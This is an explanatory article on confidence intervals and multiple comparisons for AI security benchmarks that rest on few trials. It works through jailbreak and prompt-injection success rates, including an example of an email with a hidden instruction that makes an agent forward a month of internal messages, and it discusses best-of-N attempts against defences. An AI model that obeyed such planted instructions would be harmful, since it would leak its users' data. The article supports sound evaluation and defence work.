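# Bonferroni correction, bootstrap intervals and exact binomial intervals in AI security benchmarks with few trials

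## Attack success rates and why they rest on few trials

An AI security benchmark is a standard set of attacks that researchers run against a model, or an agent built on one, to measure how often the attacks succeed. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its defined goal. Many published rates rest on only 10 to 40 trials, so chance alone can easily shift them by 10 percentage points in either direction. Exact binomial intervals, such as the standard Clopper-Pearson interval, express this uncertainty as a range around a single rate. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, and the Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence for each comparison when researchers make many at once.

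### What a benchmark table reports

In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that a model answers something it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection works on agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Anthropic gives an example in its 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in which an email contains a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages as if the user had requested it.

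A trial is one scored attempt of an attack against a system. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a comparison of single-agent and multi-agent web systems, defines a trial as one end-to-end run against one attack scenario under a fixed configuration. A program, a model or a person then judges whether the trial counts as a success. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside the test environment checks whether the injection worked. In *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), a study of attacks that reach an agent through messages from another agent, a model judged every run twice. The two verdicts agreed on 1,109 of 1,200 runs, and people decided the other 91.

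An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how success was judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack, which works by translation, scored 96.0% when success meant only that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model graded the substance of the answers.

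An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios with at least one success, and the two can differ widely. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Researchers sometimes mix the two measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 chances per request and the other had one.

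Each cell in a results table gives k successes in n trials for one combination of attack, model and defence. The defence might be, for example, a filter that inspects incoming content before the model acts on it, which cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. Rahman and Kim (2026) use "cell" in this sense in *The Framing Gap*, a study of prompt injections that try to extract a secret. They run 20 trials per cell, or 10 in a wider sweep across models. Han uses "cell" for a single run, so Han's 1,200 "cells" are 1,200 trials spread over 60 combinations.

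### Why cells are small

Attack success rates rest on few trials mostly because trials are expensive. An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and the tester pays for every step. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight general benchmarks at about $800. It puts the total for 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark, at about $46,000, and most of those benchmarks record a single trial per task. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one configuration of one agent through a software-engineering benchmark once costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. Security testing is no cheaper. In *MobileCybench* (2026), where agents look for vulnerabilities in mobile apps, a run typically costs between $4 and $20, and each configuration gets two attempts.

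Testing many combinations multiplies the cost. Han tested four conditions on three agents and five models, with 20 trials for each of the 60 combinations, or 1,200 runs in total. Each run started in a freshly rebuilt container so that traces of one attack could not affect the next. At $10 a run, which is within the MobileCybench range, the experiment would cost $12,000. Running 100 trials per combination would raise that to $60,000, while adding a sixth model at 20 trials per combination would add only $2,400. Reviewers will probably notice a missing model sooner than they notice that each combination had few trials, so a fixed budget tends to go toward more combinations rather than more trials of each.

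Test material can be scarce as well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised benchmarks need expert labels and so often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. In larger benchmarks, each rate may still rest on few examples when researchers report results by category. *AttackEval* (2026) has 250 prompt injections, but it reports rates by category, and each category has only 25.

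Some benchmarks do run many trials. A chat jailbreak may need only one reply from the model, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) scores 5,000 pairs, from 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. A public competition can recruit many attackers; *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. But when successes are rare, even thousands of trials leave results uncertain. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Claude Opus 5, a difference Anthropic treats as indistinguishable from noise.

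### The binomial model

Chouldechova and colleagues treat each observed rate as an estimate of an attack success probability, which nobody observes directly. In their example, one jailbreak scores 0.65 and another 0.40. The first jailbreak had a higher success rate in the trials that took place, but the claim that it is more effective also covers trials that nobody ran. Supporting that claim requires a model of how chance affects the number of successes.

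The usual choice is the binomial model. It supposes that each of n trials succeeds with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the outcome of another. The probability of exactly k successes is then

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. Take an attack with a true success probability of 30% and run it 20 times. The most likely count is 6, the "right" answer, but it turns up in only 19% of such experiments. In about 92% of them the count falls somewhere from 3 to 9, so that one team might publish a rate of 15% and another a rate of 45% for the same attack on the same system, with neither having made a mistake.

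More trials narrow this spread, but slowly. The standard deviation of the observed rate, a measure of its typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 30%, it is about 10 percentage points at 20 trials and 5 at 80. Halving it takes four times as many trials, which cost roughly four times as much.

Both assumptions are easy to break. Independence fails when trials share a prompt, a task or a session and tend to succeed or fail together. The assumption of a common probability fails when one cell mixes attacks of unequal strength. Rahman and Kim reworded a single attack in five ways and found success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, so a pooled rate depends heavily on which wordings the testers included. Conditions may also drift between runs. Rahman and Kim got 51 successes in 160 trials from one run of a configuration and 64 in 160 from another run of the same configuration. They name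 wording, run-to-run variation and the sampling of trials as separate sources of error, and note that an ordinary interval covers only the sampling error.

### Confidence intervals, p-values and false positives

A confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. The confidence level, such as 95%, describes the procedure that produces the range. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in the 1930s, required that a 95% procedure, used repeatedly under valid conditions, produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. This long-run share is called the coverage. Suppose that a thousand laboratories each ran the same attack 20 times against the same system and computed a 95% interval from their own counts. The intervals would vary, but with a sound procedure about 950 of them would contain the true rate. Some common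 procedures fall short of their stated coverage when trials are few.

The 95% in a published confidence interval describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. Any one interval either contains that rate or does not, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the belief that it has a 95% probability of doing so as a common fallacy. Calculating such a probability requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and produces a Bayesian credible interval. With thousands of trials, the two kinds of interval are usually nearly the same and confusing them does little harm, but prior knowledge can matter a good deal when there are only 20. For example, a tester who has seen a defence fail in ten earlier studies has good reason to doubt a confidence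 interval close to zero, which is calculated without using those studies.

Training seems to do little to prevent the error. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read these statistics. In one of the studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and more experienced respondents did no better.

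A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real difference. Suppose a developer states that an attack gets past a certain defence 30% of the time, and a tester then counts 10 successes in 20 trials. If the 30% figure is correct, the binomial formula gives a 4.8% probability of 10 or more successes. This is the p-value for testing whether the defence is weaker than the developer says. It is not the probability that the developer is right, because the calculation assumes that the developer is right. Greenland and colleagues add that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, so the 10 successes might also reflect a lenient judge or a handful of trials that all depended on the same lucky prompt.

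Researchers often announce a difference when the p-value is 0.05 or below. The announcement is a false positive if no real difference exists. The threshold limits how often false positives occur in the long run. If testers ran one test on each of 100 useless defences, they should expect at most about five to look effective. The chance that a given announcement is wrong can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 90 of 100 defences are useless, 10 work, and each test has enough trials to detect half of those that work. The tests would then flag about five good defences and up to four or five useless ones, so nearly half of the announced successes could be false. Lytsy and colleagues likewise describe the threshold as a long-run property of the procedure that does not apply to any single result.

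### An example table

The following figures are invented. An attacker plants an instruction in a web page to make an agent send a dummy password to an outside address, and a program checks whether the agent sent it. The testers run 20 trials with no defence and 20 with each of three defences.

| Configuration | Successes | Trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14 | 20 | 70% |
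| Defence A | 7 | 20 | 35% |
| Defence B | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Defence C | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Published tables often report attack success rates of 0% from few trials. Rahman and Kim report results for ten classes of attack on three models, with 20 trials for each pairing of attack and model. The success rate was 0% in 25 of the 30 pairings.

A reader choosing a defence from these four rows would want to know how uncertain each cell is, including how high the true rate for Defence C could be when the testers saw no successes. They would also want to know whether two cells differ by more than chance would explain, as with the 7 successes under Defence A and the 3 under Defence B. Comparing many pairs makes this harder to judge, because each comparison has its own chance of a false positive. Four rows make six pairs, and Han's 60 combinations would make 1,770.

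## Exact and approximate intervals for one success rate

The common methods for calculating a confidence interval use different criteria for which underlying rates are consistent with an observed count. They give nearly the same answer when there are thousands of trials, but with 20 trials their limits can differ by several percentage points, and the usual textbook formula can be badly wrong.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

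C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published their interval in 1934. Their method tests every possible rate against the observed count using the binomial formula. A 95% interval allows a 5% chance of error, with 2.5% for surprisingly high counts and 2.5% for surprisingly low ones.

Defence B in the example table has 3 successes in 20 trials. If the true rate were 10%, three or more successes would occur in 32% of experiments, so a count of 3 gives no reason to reject that rate. The probability of three or more successes falls to 7.5% at a true rate of 5%, and to 2.1% at 3%, which is below the 2.5% allowance. It equals 2.5% at a true rate of about 3.2%, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is based on the probability of three or fewer successes, which is 10.7% at a true rate of 30% and 1.6% at 40%. This probability equals 2.5% at a true rate of about 37.9%, which is the upper limit.

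Writing X for the number of successes, L for the lower limit and U for the upper limit, the two conditions are

P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 when p = L

P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 when p = U

For a different confidence level, half the permitted error replaces 0.025. The lower limit is 0% if k is 0, and the upper limit is 100% if k equals n.

Nobody needs to search for these crossing points by hand, because they are quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. (The 2.5% quantile is the value with 2.5% of the distribution below it.)

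L = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

U = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The beta distribution arises if each trial is modeled as drawing a random number uniformly between 0 and 1, with the attack succeeding if the number is below p. There are k or more successes exactly when the k-th smallest of the n numbers is below p. This number follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, so the lower limit, which is the rate at which k or more successes has a 2.5% probability, is the 2.5% quantile of that distribution. The same argument applied to the (k + 1)-th smallest number gives the upper limit.

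In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 18) returns 0.032 and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 17) returns 0.379. The same two formulas give 45.7% to 88.1% for the 14 successes with no defence, and 15.4% to 59.2% for the 7 successes under Defence A. Defence A halved the observed rate, but its interval still includes rates above 50%.

### What "exact" means

Statisticians call this interval exact because it is calculated from binomial probabilities rather than an approximation to them. If the trials are independent and share one success rate, its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever that rate is. The coverage of a 95% interval can be higher than 95%, however, and a narrower interval may offer the same guarantee.

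The guarantee follows from the construction. The interval lies entirely above the true rate only if the success count is so high that a count at least that high has a probability below 2.5%, so this happens in fewer than 2.5% of experiments. The same bound applies to intervals that lie entirely below the true rate. The interval therefore misses the true rate in at most 5% of experiments.

The exact interval's two tail probabilities usually add up to much less than 5%, because counts are whole numbers. Suppose the true rate is 30% and n is 20. The probability of ten or more successes is 4.8%, which is above the 2.5% limit for each tail, so the interval misses on the high side only at eleven or more, which has a probability of 1.7%. On the low side it misses only at one success or none, which has a probability of 0.8%. The interval therefore misses the true rate in about 2.5% of experiments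 and covers it in about 97.5%. A tester who asked for 95% coverage gets more than that, but the interval is wider as a result.

Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of the nominal 95% exact interval over all possible true rates. The average was 99.0% with 5 trials, 98.0% with 15, 97.3% with 30 and 96.5% with 100.

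### Why the normal approximation fails near 0 and 1

The interval in most introductory textbooks replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. If p̂ is the observed rate k/n, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Statisticians call it the Wald interval. For Defence B it runs from −0.6% to 30.6%. The negative lower limit is an obvious defect, but it is more serious that the upper limit is too low, because a reader would take it as the highest plausible rate at which attacks get through.

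The upper limit is too low because the formula estimates the spread from the observed rate. At 15%, the standard deviation over 20 trials is 8.0 percentage points. If the true rate were 36%, the standard deviation would be 10.7 points, and a count of 3 would be less surprising than the formula implies. The formula also uses a symmetrical normal curve, although the binomial distribution is heavily skewed when p is near 0 or 1.

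With 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, direct calculation shows that the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only 64% of the time. Most of the misses come from experiments with no successes, where the formula gives an interval of zero width.

Adding trials does not reliably improve coverage. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%, which is plausible for a well-defended agent. Coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the upper limit of the interval for exactly one success is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592. About 15% of experiments produce exactly one success, and at 592 trials all of their intervals miss the true rate.

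Textbooks usually add a condition, such as requiring both np and n(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10. A tester cannot check this because p is unknown. The condition is also too weak. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both products equal 20, yet Brown and colleagues put the coverage at 91.9%. They found that the 99% version is even worse. With 20 trials, its coverage is below 99% at every true rate and averages 88.3%. The formula is therefore especially unreliable for anyone who raises the confidence level to allow for many comparisons.

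### The Wilson, Jeffreys and mid-P intervals

Edwin B. Wilson proposed a repair in 1927. It keeps the normal curve but calculates the spread from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed rate. A candidate stays in the interval if it lies within 1.96 of its own standard deviations from p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

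[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Defence B, the interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%. Its centre is 20.6%, above the observed 15%, because the formula pulls the centre towards 50%. With 20 trials, the centre is a weighted average that gives 84% of the weight to the observed rate and 16% to 50%. The pull weakens as n grows.

Agresti and Coull turned this into a rule that needs only the textbook formula. Since z² is close to 4, the centre is close to (k + 2)/(n + 4), so the rule is to add two successes and two failures to the data before applying the formula. For Defence B this gives 4.6% to 37.1%, which improves on the −0.6% to 30.6% from the unadjusted data.

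The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian credible interval. Its prior distribution, Beta(½, ½), treats success and failure symmetrically and gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After k successes in n trials, the posterior distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. Clopper-Pearson uses one beta distribution for the lower limit and another for the upper limit, and the parameters of the Jeffreys posterior lie exactly halfway between theirs. The Jeffreys interval therefore also works well as a confidence interval.

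The mid-P interval modifies Clopper-Pearson by counting only half the probability of the observed count in each tail. This offsets the excess coverage that arises because counts are whole numbers. For Defence B, the mid-P interval is 4.0% to 35.6%. Brown and colleagues note that the mid-P and Jeffreys intervals are very similar over most of the range.

| Successes in 20 trials | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys | Normal approximation |
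|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (no defence) | 45.7% to 88.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 48.3% to 86.4% | 49.9% to 90.1% |
| 7 (Defence A) | 15.4% to 59.2% | 18.1% to 56.7% | 17.2% to 56.8% | 14.1% to 55.9% |
| 3 (Defence B) | 3.2% to 37.9% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 4.4% to 34.9% | −0.6% to 30.6% |

### Guaranteed coverage or accurate average coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether guaranteed coverage justifies wider intervals. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use a 95% interval take the figure to mean average performance over many problems with different true rates. By that standard, Wilson is much better. With 15 trials, its average coverage is 95.3%, against 98.0% for Clopper-Pearson and 81.9% for the normal approximation. With 20 trials, its coverage is between 93% and 97% for 79% of possible true rates, against only 30% for Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully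 conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 trials or fewer. They add that even users who insist on guaranteed coverage can choose better exact methods, which provide it with less excess coverage.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes exact intervals as common in applied work, despite methodologists' advice against them.

The main objection to the Wilson interval is that its coverage can be poor at some true rates even when its average coverage is good. Agresti and Coull report that with 20 trials its coverage falls below 90% for about 1% of possible true rates. Those rates are close to 0 and 1, and a good defence should bring the attack success rate close to 0. If the true rate is just under 0.9%, the Wilson interval covers it only 84% of the time, because a single success in 20 trials already puts the lower limit above the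 true rate. In this case the interval overstates the attack success rate, so the error would seldom lead someone to trust a weak defence.

The upper limit matters more because the safety claim depends on it. Wilson's upper limit for Defence B is 36.0%. If the true rate were just above that, about 3.6% of experiments would produce three or fewer successes and so give an upper limit below the true rate. This is somewhat more than the nominal 2.5%. Clopper-Pearson keeps this risk at or below 2.5% for every true rate.

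Some defences depend on the exact interval's coverage guarantee. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. To certify the outcome, its user needs a lower limit above one half on the probability that one copy votes with the majority. An interval with the right coverage only on average could not support this certificate. When all N copies agree, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/N. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six jailbreak defences, that this exceeds one half only if N is at least 6. Five unanimous votes give a limit of 48%, and six give 54%.

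The choice between Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals makes little difference in an ordinary results table. In the three example cells, their limits differ by at most about 3 percentage points, while the intervals are 31 to 44 points wide. Wilson is a sensible default for describing results, and Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice when someone will rely on the upper limit. The normal approximation is unsuitable for cells with few trials. Researchers should name the method they use so that readers can reproduce the limits.

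### How security papers use these intervals

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) use Clopper-Pearson intervals in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* to argue that jailbreak datasets are too small. Commonly used datasets hold about 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two methods with observed rates of 45% and 55% could each have a true rate of 50%. Researchers often test only part of a dataset, and Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. A 50% success rate on 40 prompts has an interval of 34% to 66%.

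They mistakenly say that the interval follows from a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible before the test, and readers may see the same mistake elsewhere. Clopper-Pearson uses no prior. A uniform prior would produce a Bayesian interval of 42.1% to 57.9% in this example, which is slightly narrower and has no coverage guarantee. Their numbers are still the correct Clopper-Pearson limits, and the mistake does not affect their conclusion. They also expect the real uncertainty to be larger than the interval shows, because models answer with some randomness and real attackers do not draw their prompts from a benchmark.

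Pratap and colleagues chose Wilson intervals for their audit because several of their rates were near 0 or 1, where the normal approximation performs poorly. For example, a defence that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains missed 91 jailbreaks among 283 records, a miss rate of 32.2% with a Wilson interval of 27.0% to 37.8%. They report the count, the total, the rate and the method, so a reader can repeat the calculation.

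### Rebuilding an interval from a published percentage

Many papers report a percentage and a number of trials but no interval. A reader can usually recover the number of successes from these and calculate an interval. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) do this for their own results in *Meta-SecAlign*, which describes a training method of the same name that teaches a model to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted data. They multiply each percentage by the number of samples, round to the nearest whole number and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval from that count.

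One test of Meta-SecAlign uses WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, with 84 attacked samples. The undefended model has an attack success rate of 2.4%. Since 2.4% of 84 is 2.016, two attacks must have succeeded, and the interval runs from 0.29% to 8.34%. An earlier defence has a rate of 1.2%, or one success, and Meta-SecAlign has a rate of 0%. The fall from 2.4% to 0% is therefore a difference of two successful attacks, which is hard to see from the percentages alone.

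A reader can repeat the procedure on any table:

1. Find n for the cell, in the same unit that the researchers used to score success.
2. Multiply n by the percentage and round to the nearest whole number k.
3. Divide k by n and check that the result rounds to the printed percentage.
4. Calculate the interval from k and n.

The right n is the number of scored outcomes, which can be smaller than the number of queries. On another benchmark, AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues tried six injection techniques on each of 208 samples and counted a sample as a success if any of the six worked. That makes 1,248 queries but 208 scored outcomes, so n is 208.

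With n trials, neighbouring success counts differ by 100/n percentage points. If this gap is larger than the rounding step, a reader can recover the exact count from a rounded percentage. Whole-number percentages are enough for up to about 100 trials, one decimal place for up to about 1,000, and two for up to about 10,000. With more trials, several counts round to the same percentage. For example, the Meta-SecAlign results include a rate of 0.2% on 31,134 samples, which fits any count from 47 to 77. The lowest count would give an interval of about 0.11% to 0.20%, and the highest about 0.20% to 0.31%. The difference is negligible in percentage points, but it matters when claiming that one rate is half of another.

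The check in the third step can expose errors. With 20 trials, every true percentage is a multiple of 5, so a printed 33% cannot be a simple share of 20 trials. The check is most useful when n is small relative to the precision of the percentage. With 949 trials and percentages printed to one decimal, about 95% of possible figures pass, but one of the Meta-SecAlign figures fails. The undefended model's rate on the AgentDojo benchmark is printed as 14.7%, but 139 successes out of 949 would round to 14.6% and 140 to 14.8%. The published interval uses 140, and using 139 would move its limits by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

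### A percentage that does not fit its trial count

A mismatch in another paper, *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), has larger consequences. The paper presents AutoInject, a method that trains a small model to write text that makes prompt injections more effective. It compares AutoInject with six hand-written attack templates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 pairs, each combining an ordinary user task with a malicious one. The paper reports testing three models on the full benchmark and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on the banking tasks, which make up 144 pairs.

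For Claude, the table of intervals lists a success rate of 1.16% for the simplest template, with n = 144. But 1.16% of 144 is 1.67, which is not a whole number of successes. One success would be 0.69% and two would be 1.39%. The Wilson interval printed beside the rate, 0.38% to 4.92%, is the interval for 2 successes in 144. It seems that someone rounded 1.67 to 2 to calculate the interval but did not update the percentage.

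Averaging over repeated runs can legitimately produce a fractional count, but it does not explain the rates for the Claude templates in *Learning to Inject*. Five successes in three runs of 144 would give 5/432, or 1.16%, but no number of equal runs from one to ten produces all four of the templates' non-zero rates (1.16%, 3.37%, 1.05% and 5.69%). Two other figures in the paper do look like averages over three runs. AutoInject's rates on the banking tasks against two OpenAI models, 36.57% and 97.69%, fit 158 and 422 successes in 432 trials.

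All four percentages match whole counts out of 949, namely 11, 32, 10 and 54. The paper's main results table reports how often the agent still completed the user's task under each of the six templates, and those six percentages also match whole counts out of 949. An arbitrary percentage with two decimals has only about a one-in-ten chance of matching a whole count out of 949, so ten matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The template results for Claude therefore almost certainly come from the full benchmark and not from the banking tasks.

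AutoInject's own result for Claude, 12.59%, matches 17 successes in 135 trials, and the accompanying task-completion rate of 98.52% matches 133 in 135. No whole number of successes in 949 or 144 trials gives 12.59%. Perhaps nine of the 144 banking pairs are missing from the result.

If this reconstruction is right, the printed intervals for the templates are too wide. Eleven successes in 949 trials give a Wilson interval of 0.65% to 2.06%, not the printed 0.38% to 4.92%. The comparison between the attacks would also be doubtful, because AutoInject's 12.59% would come from banking tasks and the best template's 5.69% from all tasks. The banking tasks appear to be easier to attack, since AutoInject succeeded against GPT-5-nano on 36.57% of the banking pairs but on only 11.49% of the full benchmark. Some or all of AutoInject's lead over the templates on Claude could therefore reflect the choice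 of tasks. The templates' success counts on the 144 banking pairs would show how much of it does.

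## What zero successful attacks can show

Defence C stopped all 20 attacks in the example table. The normal approximation and the basic bootstrap both give this result an interval of zero width. But an attack that works 5% of the time will fail all 20 times in 36% of such experiments. Twenty failed attacks can rule out success rates above the upper confidence limit, but not lower ones.

### The upper limit after a clean result

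The chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit U is the rate at which this chance equals 2.5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 20 trials, the upper limit U is 16.8%. A tester who only wants to know how high the rate could be can put the whole 5% error allowance on the upper side. This replaces 0.025 with 0.05 in the formula and gives a one-sided limit of 13.9%.

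James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described an approximation suited to mental arithmetic in a 1983 medical paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Their "rule of three" puts the one-sided limit at 3/n, or 15% for 20 trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The result is always slightly higher than the exact one-sided limit, so it errs on the side of caution. The two-sided equivalent is 3.7/n.

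| Trials without a success | Two-sided 95% interval, upper limit | One-sided 95% limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 40 | 8.8% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1% |

A results table should state the two-sided limit, 16.8% for Defence C, if its other cells have two-sided intervals. Testers can report the one-sided limit if they decided before the experiment to report only upper limits and they label it as one-sided. Switching to it after seeing no successful attacks breaks the coverage guarantee. If a tester does this and the true rate is 14%, the interval misses the true rate in the 4.9% of experiments with no successes and the 1.5% with seven or more. The total is 6.4%, above the 5% error rate that the tester claims.

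### From one attempt to many

Attackers can usually try again. At a success rate of 16.8%, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 84% of the time. After n clean trials, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success in m further attempts is 1 − 0.025^(m/n). When m equals n, this limit is 97.5% however large n is, so 20 clean trials cannot rule out an attack that is almost certain to succeed at least once in the next 20 attempts. Lowering the limit for ten attempts to 5% would require 720 clean trials. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be far smaller.

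Real attempts often depart from this calculation. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% by the eighth attempt, but the measured rate was only 78.6% by the 200th. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for the previous model, with success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independence would predict 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

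The most likely reason is that targets differ. If an attack always works on one scenario in five and never on the others, its overall success rate is 20% whether it gets one attempt per scenario or a thousand. Calculating the risk from repeated attempts as if every scenario had the average success rate therefore overstates that risk.

An attacker who varies the approach can succeed more often than independent attempts would. Rahman and Kim tested five rewordings of one attack, and a randomly chosen version succeeded 52% of the time. Repeating a failed version would have gained the attacker little, but the chance that at least one attempt worked rose to 82% with two different versions and 96% with three. Independent attempts with a 52% success rate would give 77% and 89%.

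### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) build the differences between targets into a forecasting method called SABER, which they present in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They give each harmful request its own success probability per attempt and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the share of requests that survive N attempts is then approximately

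Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The survivors dwindle quickly when α is large and slowly when it is small. (The paper states the reverse at one point, which contradicts its own formula.)

To forecast how many requests will survive N attempts, the tester runs n attempts on every request, fits α and β to the success counts, and multiplies the observed share of survivors by (n/N)^α. For example, if α is 0.4 and 40% of requests survive 100 attempts, the forecast is that 16% will survive 1,000 attempts, which raises the attack success rate from 60% to 84%.

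Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate over 1,000 attempts. The twelve prediction errors in their results table average 1.66 percentage points, although their introduction gives a mean of 1.25. The largest error was 6.05 points, where they predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety assessment.

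The simpler method compared with SABER had a mean error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's observed success rate as the true rate, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In the case where SABER was 6 points too low, the simpler method was more than 21 points too low.

The experiments also show that testing each request only once can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalisation worked less often than an attack from a specially trained model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

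SABER cannot give a useful forecast when no attack succeeds on any request. Its best fit then sets every success probability to zero, so it forecasts a 0% success rate for any number of attempts. The beta model also implies that every request breaks eventually. An appendix adds a share of unbreakable requests, but with 100 attempts these are hard to distinguish from requests that break once in 10,000 attempts. The method assumes that attempts on the same request are independent and have a fixed success rate, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from refusals.

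### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test would miss a given true harm rate. Kaur calls a clean result from a system that does produce harm "false certification". Its probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true harm rate and n is the number of prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would miss a harm rate of 1% in 0.5% of runs and a rate of 0.1% in 59.4%. Keeping false certification below 5% takes 299 prompts for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. These are the sample sizes at which the one-sided limit falls to 1% and 0.1%. A cell with 20 trials would miss a rate of 1% in 82% of experiments.

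Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible harm rates, one twice the other. A clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by the probability of that result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For Defence C's 20 trials, comparing attack success rates of 30% and 15% gives a ratio of (0.70/0.85)²⁰, or about 0.02, so the odds on 30% fall by a factor of nearly 50. Comparing 2% and 1% gives a ratio of 0.82, so the same trials barely help distinguish between rates this low.

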